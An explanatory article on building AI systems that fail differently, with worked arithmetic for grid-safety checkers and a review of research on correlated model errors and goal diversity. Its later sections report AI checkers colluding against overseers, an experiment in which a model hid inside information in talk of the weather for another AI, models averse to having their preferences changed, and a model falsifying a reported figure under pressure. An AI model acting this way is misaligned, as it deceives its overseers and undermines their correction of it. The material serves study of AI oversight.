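# Engineering diversity among AI systems so that they fail differently

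## Several AI systems as backup for one another: the idea and its arithmetic

Engineering diversity among AI systems means building or choosing several systems for the same task so that they make mistakes on different cases. This property, called error diversity, lets the systems back one another up. When one gives a wrong answer, another can catch it, and when one breaks down or its owner has to withdraw it, another can take its place. Engineers use the term redundancy for installing more components than a job needs, so that the job still gets done when one fails. Aircraft carry spare flight computers for this reason, and nuclear plants have spare pumps. But a spare helps only if it works when the original fails, and two AI systems built in similar ways may well fail on the same cases.

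### When people can no longer step in

For most software, the last backup has been a person who knew the job, but that person's skill fades with disuse. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory white paper on electricity transmission and distribution, warn that grid staff who hand tasks to AI may lose the skill and sense of context those tasks require. This loss matters when the AI is unavailable, and when it makes a risky decision that nobody left in the control room can recognise as risky.

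Scientific American reported on a study that measured something similar in medicine. The specialists in the study had an AI tool for finding adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn cancerous, on some days but not on others. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it. The comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients. Still, a drop of about a fifth within months is large for experienced specialists.

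An organisation that replaces people with AI can sometimes reverse the decision. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant that reportedly did the work of 700 people, then committed to rehiring after service got worse on unusual cases. Klarna could do this because plenty of people still knew how to do the job. Stewart and colleagues want manual fallback for high-consequence actions on the grid, but they also expect grid operation to become too complex for people to work out unaided. Where a fallback is needed and people can't provide it unaided, other AI systems are the main candidates.

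Chin and colleagues argue that civilisation has been resilient because its many institutions fail for unrelated reasons. If a handful of similar models takes over decisions now made by many people, those models will tend to make the same mistakes. The paper cites an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software. Market share is a loose proxy for similarity, since three companies could in principle sell very different products.

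Monoculture is the usual word for many users depending on the same model, or on models that behave alike. The term comes from farming, where a single pest can destroy the whole harvest of a farmer who plants only one crop. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that the common objections to monoculture either fail or are not decisive. Their main example is hiring, where critics fear that one shared algorithm will shut the same applicant out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture makes such exclusion more likely. The case for backup is narrower and does not depend on what one concludes about hiring. An operator that pays for a second system wants it to be right when the first is wrong, and a copy of the first cannot do that.

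### What a model is made from, and what can differ

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training process sets instead of a programmer. Developers start with a training corpus, the text and other data from which the model learns. They choose an architecture, the layout by which one calculation feeds the next. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. Developers also choose an objective, the score that training is meant to improve. For a language model, this is at first its success at predicting the next word of a text. The model then goes through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on narrower material, often with people's ratings of its answers as the score. The development team also decides what data to throw out, which tests count and when the model is good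 enough to release.

A developer can vary any of these ingredients. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists size, architecture, later training and standing instructions among the ways systems can differ, but its experiments vary only the training data.

The same list, read in reverse, shows how systems end up alike. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, rate the risk highest when every system runs on the same base model. They describe this as the normal situation, because making systems different costs money and gives up the convenience of a standard. Even separate base models often share the transformer design, large parts of their training data (such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages) and similar fine-tuning methods. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical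 bank with five fraud-detection agents, all fine-tuned from one model. Fraudsters find a wording that the base model misreads. All five agents pass the transactions, and the bank records high confidence because they agree.

Training a large model from scratch takes so much data and computing power that companies often adapt a pre-trained one instead, as Stewart and colleagues explain. Three products with different brand names can therefore contain the same model, and a buyer may not know it.

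### Three systems checking a grid

We can put numbers on this with a fairly realistic example from power grid operation. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model that proposes which transmission lines to open when a utility cuts power to reduce wildfire risk. Conventional grid software then verifies the proposal. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) points out that one overlooked violation of the grid's safety limits can damage equipment or cause a blackout. It argues that trusted calculation tools should produce the numbers and that a separate check should test them before they reach the operator.

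Suppose a grid operator uses three AI systems to check switching plans, the step-by-step instructions for opening and closing lines. Ordinary software has already done the electrical calculations, and the AI systems judge things that software cannot, such as whether the plan fits the maintenance records and the positions of repair crews. Each system answers "safe" or "unsafe" without access to the others' answers, and the operator follows the majority. Each system is wrong on 4% of plans. The operator and all the figures are invented.

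A joint failure occurs when two or more systems are wrong on the same plan. How often that happens depends on how their errors are related. The simplest assumption is that the errors are independent, meaning that one system being wrong on a plan does not change the probability that another is. The probability that the systems are all wrong is then the product of their individual error probabilities.

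- All three are wrong on 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.000064 of plans, or 0.0064%. This figure is the all-wrong rate.
- One particular pair is wrong while the remaining system is right on 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.001536 of plans. There are three possible pairs, so exactly two systems are wrong on 0.004608.
- The majority is wrong in either situation: 0.004608 + 0.000064 = 0.004672, or 0.47%.

So three mediocre checkers make one rather good one. Voting cuts the error rate from 4% to under half a percent.

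Now suppose that all three systems get the same one plan in a hundred wrong, perhaps because they learned about a certain type of switch from the same outdated manual. The manual is a common cause, something the systems share that makes them fail together. Each system is still wrong on 4% of plans overall, so the calculation starts by splitting that 4% into the 1% that all three get wrong for this shared reason and the remaining 3%.

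- The common cause accounts for 1 percentage point. The other 3 points must come from the remaining 99% of plans, on which each system is therefore wrong with probability 0.03 ÷ 0.99 = 0.0303. Errors on those plans are independent, as before.
- On those plans all three are wrong with probability 0.0303³ = 0.000028, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.0303² × 0.9697 = 0.00267.
- The all-wrong rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000028 = 0.01003, or about 1%.
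- The majority is wrong on 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.00267 + 0.000028) = 0.0127, or about 1.27%.

All the systems are now wrong at once about 157 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The table compares the two cases and includes two more results from the same method.

| | Errors independent | One plan in 100 defeats every system |
|---|---|---|
| A single system is wrong | 4% | 4% |
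| Majority of three is wrong | 0.47% | 1.27% |
| All three are wrong | 0.0064% | 1.00% |
| Majority of five is wrong | 0.06% | 1.03% |
| A unanimous verdict of three is wrong | 1 in 13,800 | 1 in 91 |

The top row is 4% in both columns, so an operator who tests the systems one at a time cannot tell which column applies. Adding two checkers cuts the majority's error rate nearly eightfold if errors are independent, but by less than a fifth if they are not, because the rate cannot fall below 1% however many systems with the same defect are added.

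The bottom row concerns how reliable a unanimous verdict is. With independent errors, all three systems are right on 0.96³ = 88.5% of plans and all wrong on 0.0064%, so a unanimous verdict is almost never mistaken. With the common cause, they are all right on about 90.3% and all wrong on 1%, so about one unanimous verdict in 91 is mistaken. Operators also get less warning of the majority's mistakes. When errors are independent and the majority is wrong, one system dissents nearly 99% of the time, which might prompt an alert operator to look again. With the common cause, no system dissents in 79% of the cases where the majority is wrong. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, likewise warns that correlated failure looks like successful confirmation to anyone who monitors only the outputs.

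Voting is still worth having in the bad case, since 1.27% is less than a third of 4%. But the operator must not quote 0.47% to a regulator, because that figure assumes independent errors. People who rely on a second chance can overestimate its value in the same way. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that when errors are correlated, trying another bank or employer after a refusal helps applicants far less than it would if errors were independent, and the same people are liable to be harmed everywhere.

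### What reliability engineers already know about common causes

Nuclear engineers have used this kind of arithmetic for decades to estimate the frequency of common cause failures, which the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as multiple failures that arise from shared root causes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for its risk analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), sets out several methods, of which the beta factor model is the simplest. It splits a component's total failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a common part, βQ, which is the probability of a failure that affects every component in the group. In the grid example Q is 4% and the common part is 1%, so β is 25%. The chance that all three fail is then roughly (0.75 × 0.04)³ + 0.25 × 0.04 = 1.003%, which matches the longer calculation.

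The model covers only failures of a single system and failures of the whole group. It leaves out causes that defeat exactly two of the three systems, even though two are enough to carry a vote. For its own plant models, the NRC uses a more detailed method that calculates from recorded failures what share involved one component, two components, three and so on. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the simpler approach to the software in digital control systems. Under its definition, a common cause failure needs both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which is a route by which the cause reaches more than one component. For three AI systems, a bad manual can be the shared cause and a shared training corpus the coupling mechanism.

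In nuclear plants, a common cause can also disable backups that were designed to differ. Some reactors have backup feedwater pumps with different drives, one an electric motor and another a steam turbine, so that a fault in one drive does not disable the other pump. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, both types failed in a single event because of their packing, the material that seals the pump shaft, rather than their drives. Such failures are rare, as the NRC found no comparable event between 2006 and 2020. The handbook also cautions that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design, and that redundant components with different designs may still share an environment and a maintenance routine.

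For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to treat systems from three suppliers as independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. Systems would sometimes fail together even without a shared defect, because some cases are harder than others for any system.

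### What the operator has to find out

A grid operator who wants the left-hand column of the table therefore has to know which differences between systems change the figures. A new supplier may change nothing if the corpus stays the same, and a new corpus may change little if every team cleans its data in the same way. Somebody then has to create the differences that matter, by training on other data, using another architecture or objective, or giving the job to people who have not worked together. To check that the differences are real, the operator has to run all the systems on the same plans and count the joint failures. Somebody also has to pay for systems that, on most days, only repeat the first one's answer. Small utilities are badly placed to do this. They mostly buy AI inside finished products and, as Stewart and colleagues observe, often lack the bargaining power to get a supplier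 to change anything.

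## Deciding what should differ: mistakes or goals

The three checkers in the grid example tried to tell safe switching plans from unsafe ones, but on some plans they couldn't. A checker can also pass a dangerous plan because training has given it a goal that the plan serves. For instance, if the people who rated its answers disliked delays, it may have learned to approve whatever keeps work moving. Such a system might describe the danger correctly when asked and still approve the plan.

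Error diversity helps when systems fail through ignorance, but some writers propose goal diversity for cases where the systems' aims are misplaced. Goal diversity is the degree to which systems pursue, or act as if they pursued, different ends. This definition applies whether or not a program can really want anything, since an operator has to deal with a checker that steadily favours plans that keep the power on over plans that reduce fire risk in either case.

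### Four sets of checkers

The systems in a set can share both their errors and their goals, only their errors, only their goals, or neither, so the operator has four kinds of set to choose from.

| | The operator's three checkers | Protects against | Lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors, same goals | Three copies of one model | A crashed server, a random slip | Every blind spot and every bad aim of that model |
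| Different errors, same goals | Three models with different training data, all meant to judge safety | Honest mistakes | A fault in the shared aim |
| Same errors, different goals | One base model, fine-tuned to maintain supply, to prevent fires and to protect crews | A checker that shades its verdict to suit its own end | Anything the base model misunderstands |
| Different errors, different goals | Three models that differ in both respects | Some honest mistakes and some shaded verdicts | Plans that happen to suit every checker's end |

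AI systems can share the same goals and still protect against honest mistakes, as long as they make different errors. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) expect deep scientific breakthroughs to come from groups of AI agents that differ in what they know. Those agents work together, so they presumably share a goal.

The models in such a set can still fail together if they share an aim. For example, if all three suppliers rewarded quick approvals in training, three models with quite different knowledge could each recognise a dangerous plan and still approve it.

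Giving the checkers different goals might break up that agreement, but it would also bring their priorities into conflict. A split vote among checkers with the same goal means that at least one has misjudged the plan, whereas with different goals it may only mean that one checker puts fire prevention ahead of supply. The operator then has to settle that policy question before anyone can open a line, and there is little time to do so in fire weather.

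Adding a second system with a different goal also doesn't make a system with the wrong goal safe. Imagine that one checker has learned to avoid customer complaints and another to avoid lawsuits over fires. Each blocks some plans that the other would pass. But both will pass a plan that cuts power to a remote valley for two days, because few people there will complain and a power line that is switched off can't start a fire. To protect the people in the valley, at least one checker would have to count their interests.

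### Whether differences can prevent collusion

Much of the interest in goal diversity comes from a worry about systems far more capable than the people who oversee them. If other AI systems had to check their work, all the systems might collude against their users. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* compares this problem to the one James Madison faced in designing the US Constitution. Madison and his colleagues could not count on good rulers, so they set institutions with conflicting ends and limited powers against one another. The chapter argues that in a world of many AI systems, each would be a small player that depends on the others and so has an interest in keeping the rules. This works only as long as no system or bloc of systems grows strong enough to do without the rest.

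Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, has made the most detailed case that people can prevent collusion. The argument first appeared in a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, restates it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People can use an AI system that they don't trust if other systems check its answers, provided that the checkers don't collude with it.
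2. Collusion depends on conditions. It is easier when the parties are few and alike, talk freely, meet repeatedly and see one another's moves. It also helps if the scheme can survive a few defectors, and if everyone knows that all this is so.
3. Each condition has an opposite that makes collusion harder. The systems can be numerous and differ in training, knowledge and role. They can have narrow channels of communication and face one-off decisions, and a single defector can be enough to wreck the scheme.
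4. Builders can create these opposites, and often have ordinary reasons to. Competing proposals improve the answers, critics of different kinds find more faults, and each system needs only the information for its own task.
5. A capable but selfish system in such an arrangement would work out that the others are likely to expose it, so collusion would be a losing strategy.

Drexler concludes that a set of systems can be trustworthy even if no single member is. In a large project, some systems would compete to propose plans and others would compete to criticise them. People would choose among the plans, and separate systems would carry out and monitor the work.

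The claim about numbers holds only if the systems also differ. Suppose a bad plan succeeds only if no checker reports it, and each checker independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. With three checkers, the plan succeeds 0.8³ = 51% of the time, and with twenty, it succeeds 0.8²⁰ = 1.2% of the time. If the twenty are copies that always make the same decision, the plan succeeds 80% of the time, the same as with one checker.

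The condition about defectors also conflicts with our grid operator's majority rule, under which two colluding checkers outvote an honest third. To get the protection Drexler describes, the operator would have to let a single objection stop a plan, which would also stop more safe plans. If each checker wrongly objects to 4% of safe plans and these errors are independent, three checkers stop 1 − 0.96³ = 11.5% of safe plans, and twenty stop 56%. A small utility could probably review one safe plan in nine by hand, but not more than half of them.

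Narrow channels are harder to build than they sound. The Foresight Institute chapter describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, but it was allowed to discuss the weather. When asked about the shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI system decoded the remark and changed its investment advice. A checker that can write free-text comments on a plan could pass hidden messages in a similar way.

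Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, objected when Drexler republished the argument in 2022. Yudkowsky thinks it rash to expect a human design to stop twenty systems much smarter than people from cooperating if they can all benefit from it. The systems could predict one another's reasoning and cooperate with those likely to reciprocate. People can't take part in this cooperation because they can't predict the systems' reasoning well enough.

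On this view, giving systems merely different goals doesn't help. Suppose two systems have unrelated goals, and each scores 1 if its own goal prevails and 0 if the other's prevails or if people shut both down. A pact to remove human control and then toss a coin to decide whose goal prevails is worth 0.5 to each, while a shutdown is worth 0. The pact is no better than a shutdown only if the goals are direct opposites, so that the other system's victory scores −1 and the coin toss averages 0.

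Yudkowsky grants that some possible set of superintelligent systems would betray one another, since almost any coherent mind is possible. But developers can only build the minds that current training can produce, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can control this training well enough to give two systems exactly opposite goals.

Drexler answers that counting minds is a mistake, because he sees intelligence as a capacity for doing tasks, which a system can have without being an agent with plans for the world. A language model trained to predict text can imitate many kinds of agent without having a lasting goal of its own. Yudkowsky had accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what use they would be once stronger ones existed. Drexler would use the weaker systems immediately for bounded jobs, such as engineering design and simulated attack and defence, so that good protections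 are in place before the stronger systems arrive.

Neither writer denies that a set of non-colluding systems could exist. That is all Drexler set out to show, but it doesn't much help someone who has to buy three particular products. The reply about goalless predictors applies less well to an agent with tools and a record of its earlier steps than to a model that answers one question and forgets it. Premise 5 is a prediction about how very capable systems would reason, and tests on weaker ones can't settle it. Still, several of the conditions are easy for a grid operator to meet. The checkers can work without seeing one another's answers or remembering earlier plans, which also keeps them from copying one another's shortcuts. These precautions are worth taking whichever writer is right.

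### Many owners or few

A related dispute concerns who should control powerful AI. Naam (2026) argues for spreading it widely in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*. Ramez Naam, who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, regards concentrated power as the greatest risk. An earlier essay, *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, contrasts a world with one supremely powerful AI, built by whichever trustworthy people got there first, with a world in which almost everyone has access to many. Naam reads history as favouring plural societies and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is an exception. He admits that a plural world will have accidents and malicious use.

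Naam would also like developers to use each other's AI systems to check their own. Naam thinks several competing companies would be much better than one, even if their models were closed, and that open-weight models would help further. Naam would reconsider if persuaded that a single model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. A reader of the earlier essay objected that having many kinds of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would not make anyone safer.

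The argument for keeping the strongest models in few hands is that their use can then be controlled. As *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out, a company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can cut off a dangerous customer, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model anonymously. The post's main concern is unskilled and disturbed people, who have the most to gain from expert help in killing. Supporters of open weights reply that criminals will get such models anyway and that defenders need them too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, have signed a letter supporting open weights, while no one publicly claims to lead the opposing side. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which developers release models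 in tiers according to demonstrated safety and withhold those that pose a credible threat of misuse.

Much of this dispute is about people's goals, and about who gets to direct the systems and who can stop them. Naam's historical evidence is about societies, and it doesn't show that three AI checkers with different aims will judge a switching plan better than three with the same aims. Using three closed models from three companies protects the operator if one company raises prices or withdraws a product. A downloaded open-weight model gives more protection, since no supplier can take it back. Neither arrangement guarantees that the models have different goals.

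### How far the goals of separate models differ

Anyone who hopes to get goal diversity by buying from several developers assumes that separately trained models end up with different goals. The best-known evidence points the other way. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from getting a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. From each model's choices the team estimated the utility of every outcome, a number that is higher the more strongly the model favours it. The estimates let utilities vary from one answer to the next, with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

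P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

The team then compared the models' lists of utilities. The better two models did on a standard test of general knowledge, the more alike their utilities were. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the reason, though they did not vary the data to test this. More capable models were also more averse to outcomes in which their own preferences would later change. This aversion gives models that are supposed to be rivals a shared interest against their overseers.

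A later experiment found even closer agreement. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had ten models, five American and five Chinese, choose among actions that expressed different values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. They recorded how often each model chose each of ten values. For every pair of models, these frequencies correlated at 0.99 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match. Between pairs of individual people, the correlation ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

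The contrast with people is probably exaggerated. Most models answered some 75,000 queries each and a person only about 107, so the human profiles vary more by chance alone. Averaging also hides disagreement, because two models can choose differently in many single cases and still favour security equally often overall. When Huang and colleagues averaged their 47 human participants, the result matched the models' at 0.99 as well. So the models share an overall order of values, but an operator can't infer that they would decide the same way about a particular plan.

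Models agree less when they have to do the work they choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten providers pairs of tasks and required them to pick one and start on it. When the tasks were ten types of question, the median pair of models had rankings that correlated at about 0.79. For job tasks from nine sectors of the economy, the correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models showed no relation. With only nine sectors, a single pair would need a correlation of roughly 0.7 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so some of this apparent variety may be noise.

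When given a choice, all 20 models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues measured which questions the models picked, not whether they answered dishonestly when they had no choice. But different brands share this tendency, which should worry anyone who buys checkers, because a checker may have to tell a control room that its plan is unsafe.

Preferences measured in this way may not be fixed goals. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the *Utility Engineering* experiment with five models and 50 outcomes, but placed the choices inside different writing tasks, such as a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of preferences stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but the finer order changed. Averaged over the models, 61% of outcomes changed rank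 between at least two tasks, and the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another shifted by a factor of about 2.5 for the typical pair. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death there when the task was a school essay, but it did so for none of them when the task was a news article.

A model's preference ranking may also have little effect on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried to use models' measured preferences to get better work out of them and found no reliable effect. Similar rankings are therefore weaker evidence of shared goals than they first appear, and rankings are a poor basis for choosing models with different goals.

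Experiments on conduct show clearer differences, but which company developed a model doesn't explain them well. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) used 32 dilemmas to measure how readily models endorse harming one person for a greater benefit. Google's Gemma 3 endorsed it more than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, by 1.03 points on the study's statistical scale, but two Alibaba models, QwQ and Qwen2.5, differed by about 1.6 points.

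*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closest to isolating the cause. The study put models into 248 situations that tempt them to break a norm, and separately asked them what the person in that situation ought to do. In one, a hospital administrator must report the average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes, but a bonus that pays for several jobs requires an average under 30. OLMo-3, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, judged that the administrator should report the true figure. But when placed in the administrator's role, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the situations used to screen its actions, it acted against its own judgment about one time in five.

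The tests detected no such gap in models from Alibaba and OpenAI, or in Tulu 3, which Ai2 made from Meta's Llama 3.1. They did detect one in Meta's own assistant, which was made from the same base model. So later training determines whether a model acts on its judgment, at least among models of this modest size. Two products can share a base model and most of its knowledge and still behave differently under pressure.

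This difference is real, but it isn't the kind Madison or Drexler had in mind, because a model that falsifies a waiting time and one that reports it honestly don't hold each other in check. The honest model is better behaved, so the operator should simply buy that one.

Similar caution applies to the published documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft describe how their models should behave. Their differences reflect deliberate choices about aims, but all describe assistants meant to serve people within limits. A model that faithfully followed any of them would be a variant of the same assistant, with no reason to expose the others. The documents also state only what each developer intends, and the two assistants built on Llama 3.1 show how much depends on the training that follows.

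A written rule can even lead models to agree on the wrong answer. Reblitz-Richardson also tested cases where obeying an approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present. When OLMo-3 and OpenAI's model reasoned about the stakes first, they shifted towards following the rule and away from protecting that person. If the grid operator gives all its checkers the same flawed procedure, careful reasoning may make them agree on the harmful answer.

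### Which difference to ask for

A sensible rule for a buyer is to give the systems the same goal and vary whatever could cause mistakes. If the systems might cover up one another's mistakes, the buyer should also give them opposed jobs, but not opposed goals. For example, a checker told to find every fault in a plan works against the system that proposed it, but both aim to keep the grid safe, so the operator knows how to interpret an objection. Each system should also have aims that the operator would accept if that system were the only one. If the operator would keep a system only because a rival is watching it, safety depends entirely on the rival.

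To find out which problem it has, the operator can borrow the method of Reblitz-Richardson, who paired every situation with a version that removed the pressure. Engineers would write a set of switching plans with known faults and submit each plan twice, once with a looming deadline and a penalty for delay, and once without. The tests should match the format of the control room's real work, since Trhlik and colleagues found that the task surrounding a choice can change the choice. If a checker misses the fault both times, it probably lacks knowledge, and a second system with other training data may catch what it misses. If it misses the fault mainly under pressure, more knowledge won't help. The operator should replace that checker, because it would be unreliable in urgent situations, when an honest answer matters most.

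## Measuring whether AI systems fail together

Test plans with known faults can tell a grid operator more than which checker to replace. If every checker judges the same plans, the records also show whether they miss the same faults. The procedure is short:

1. Fix a set of cases with known answers before any system has seen them.
2. Run every system on every case and record each result separately.
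3. Choose a baseline, meaning the number of joint failures to expect from systems whose errors have nothing to do with one another.
4. Count the actual joint failures and compare.

As the example of the three grid checkers showed, accuracy scores alone don't reveal shared mistakes, so the operator needs the case-by-case records. Researchers disagree mostly about which baseline to compare these records against. The same records can look like strong evidence that models are alike under one baseline and no evidence under another.

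### Two checkers and a thousand plans

Suppose checkers A and B judge 1,000 plans and each get 40 wrong. The outdated manual in the earlier example would produce roughly the counts below.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 931 | 29 |
| A wrong | 29 | 11 |

If the two systems' errors were independent, they would fail together on 0.04 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 1.6 cases on average, but here they fail together on 11. Researchers summarise such counts in several ways.

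| Measure | Calculation | A and B | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | Both wrong ÷ all plans | 1.1% | 0.16% |
| Observed over expected joint failures | 11 ÷ 1.6 | 6.9 | 1 |
| Chance that both are wrong when at least one is | 11 ÷ 69 | 16% | 2% |
| Share of A's mistakes that B exposes | 29 ÷ 40 | 73% | 96% |
| Correlation of errors | Formula below | 0.24 | 0 |

Correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the two systems fail on exactly the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how it relates to joint failure:

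P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the excess. For A and B the sum is 0.0016 + 0.245 × 0.0384 = 0.011. The error rates also set limits, because two systems can't share more mistakes than the better one makes. A and B could have had anywhere from 0 to 40 joint failures with the same accuracy scores.

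Papers often report only the correlation, and a buyer who relies on it can choose badly. Suppose the operator replaces B with a very different system that lowers the correlation to 0.1 but is wrong on 12% of plans. Both checkers are then wrong on 0.04 × 0.12 + 0.1 × √(0.0384 × 0.1056) = 1.1% of plans. Joint failures are as frequent as before, despite the lower correlation, because the new checker is wrong more often than B was.

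Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they tested 15 open-weight models on five collections of true and false claims. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, this share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. So the operator can gain far more by testing particular pairs than by following a rule to buy from different families.

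### Wrong answers that match

If two checkers can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", they always agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer. On a question with four or ten possible answers, two systems can give different wrong answers, and the user can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong. The dangerous case is when both give the same wrong answer, because the user then has no disagreement to notice.

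*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* splits the chance that two systems give the same wrong answer, given that at least one is wrong, into two factors. The first is the chance that both are wrong given that at least one is, and the second is the chance that their answers match given that both are wrong. For A and B, the product is 16% × 100% = 16%. If they had chosen among several remedies for a faulty plan and matched in half of the cases where both were wrong, it would be 16% × 50% = 8%.

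*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The baseline is a pair of systems that pick at random among the wrong options. On a four-option question, such a pair would match a third of the time. The measure doesn't show how often both models are wrong. Two excellent models that failed together on only one question would score 100% if they gave the same wrong answer.

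Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start instead from an older measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two systems agree here when both are right or both are wrong. k corrects for chance agreement, which is high when systems are accurate. Two independent systems that are each 90% accurate agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of cases, while two that are each 50% accurate agree on only 50%. A k of 0 means the systems agree no more than their accuracies imply, and 1 means they always agree. For A and B, k is 0.24, the same as their correlation, because the two measures are always equal when systems have equal error rates.

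Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident a model was. Goel and colleagues change both things in a measure they call CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It keeps the form of the equation but calculates the two quantities differently:

- Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Models that split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 between two options count as nearly alike, although their top choices differ.
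- Expected agreement is p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × 1/(n − 1), where p̄ is the average probability a model gives to the right option and n is the number of options. If n varies, the last factor is an average over the questions.

Suppose two models are each 70% accurate, are always fully confident, and answer questions with four options. Their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they give the same answer to 70% of the questions, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.375. For "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts without probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency, so the grid operator can use the simpler formula.

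### What the leaderboards show

Leaderboards rank models by their test scores, and some publish every model's answer to every question. Kim and colleagues used two of these. One, from the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models, mostly open-weight, and 12,032 questions that usually had ten options. The other, Stanford University's HELM, covered 71 models, many commercial, and 14,042 questions with four options.

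On the Hugging Face questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, against 13% for random picks. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time, against 33%. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the random baseline. That baseline is low, though, because test writers include wrong options that look right, and any system that doesn't know the answer is likely to pick one of those.

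Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each trait of a pair of models adds to their agreement, with the other traits held fixed. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where the architecture of commercial models is often secret, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy had a much larger effect there. Two models of average accuracy from different companies matched on about 60% of joint errors, while two that were each one standard deviation more accurate matched on about 74%.

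A buyer who chooses a second model from a different company rather than the same one can expect only a small drop in matching errors, from about 62% to 60% on HELM and from 46% to 40% on the Hugging Face questions. Even that drop isn't guaranteed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the test, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related.

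Goel and colleagues measured how similarity changes as models improve. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands of accuracy and compared each model only with those in its band from other developers, so that adaptations of one model would not inflate the result. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests they used. Both teams studied models that are now about two years old or older, and today's models are much stronger. If the trend has continued, which is an extrapolation, pairs of current models are more alike than the pairs these teams measured.

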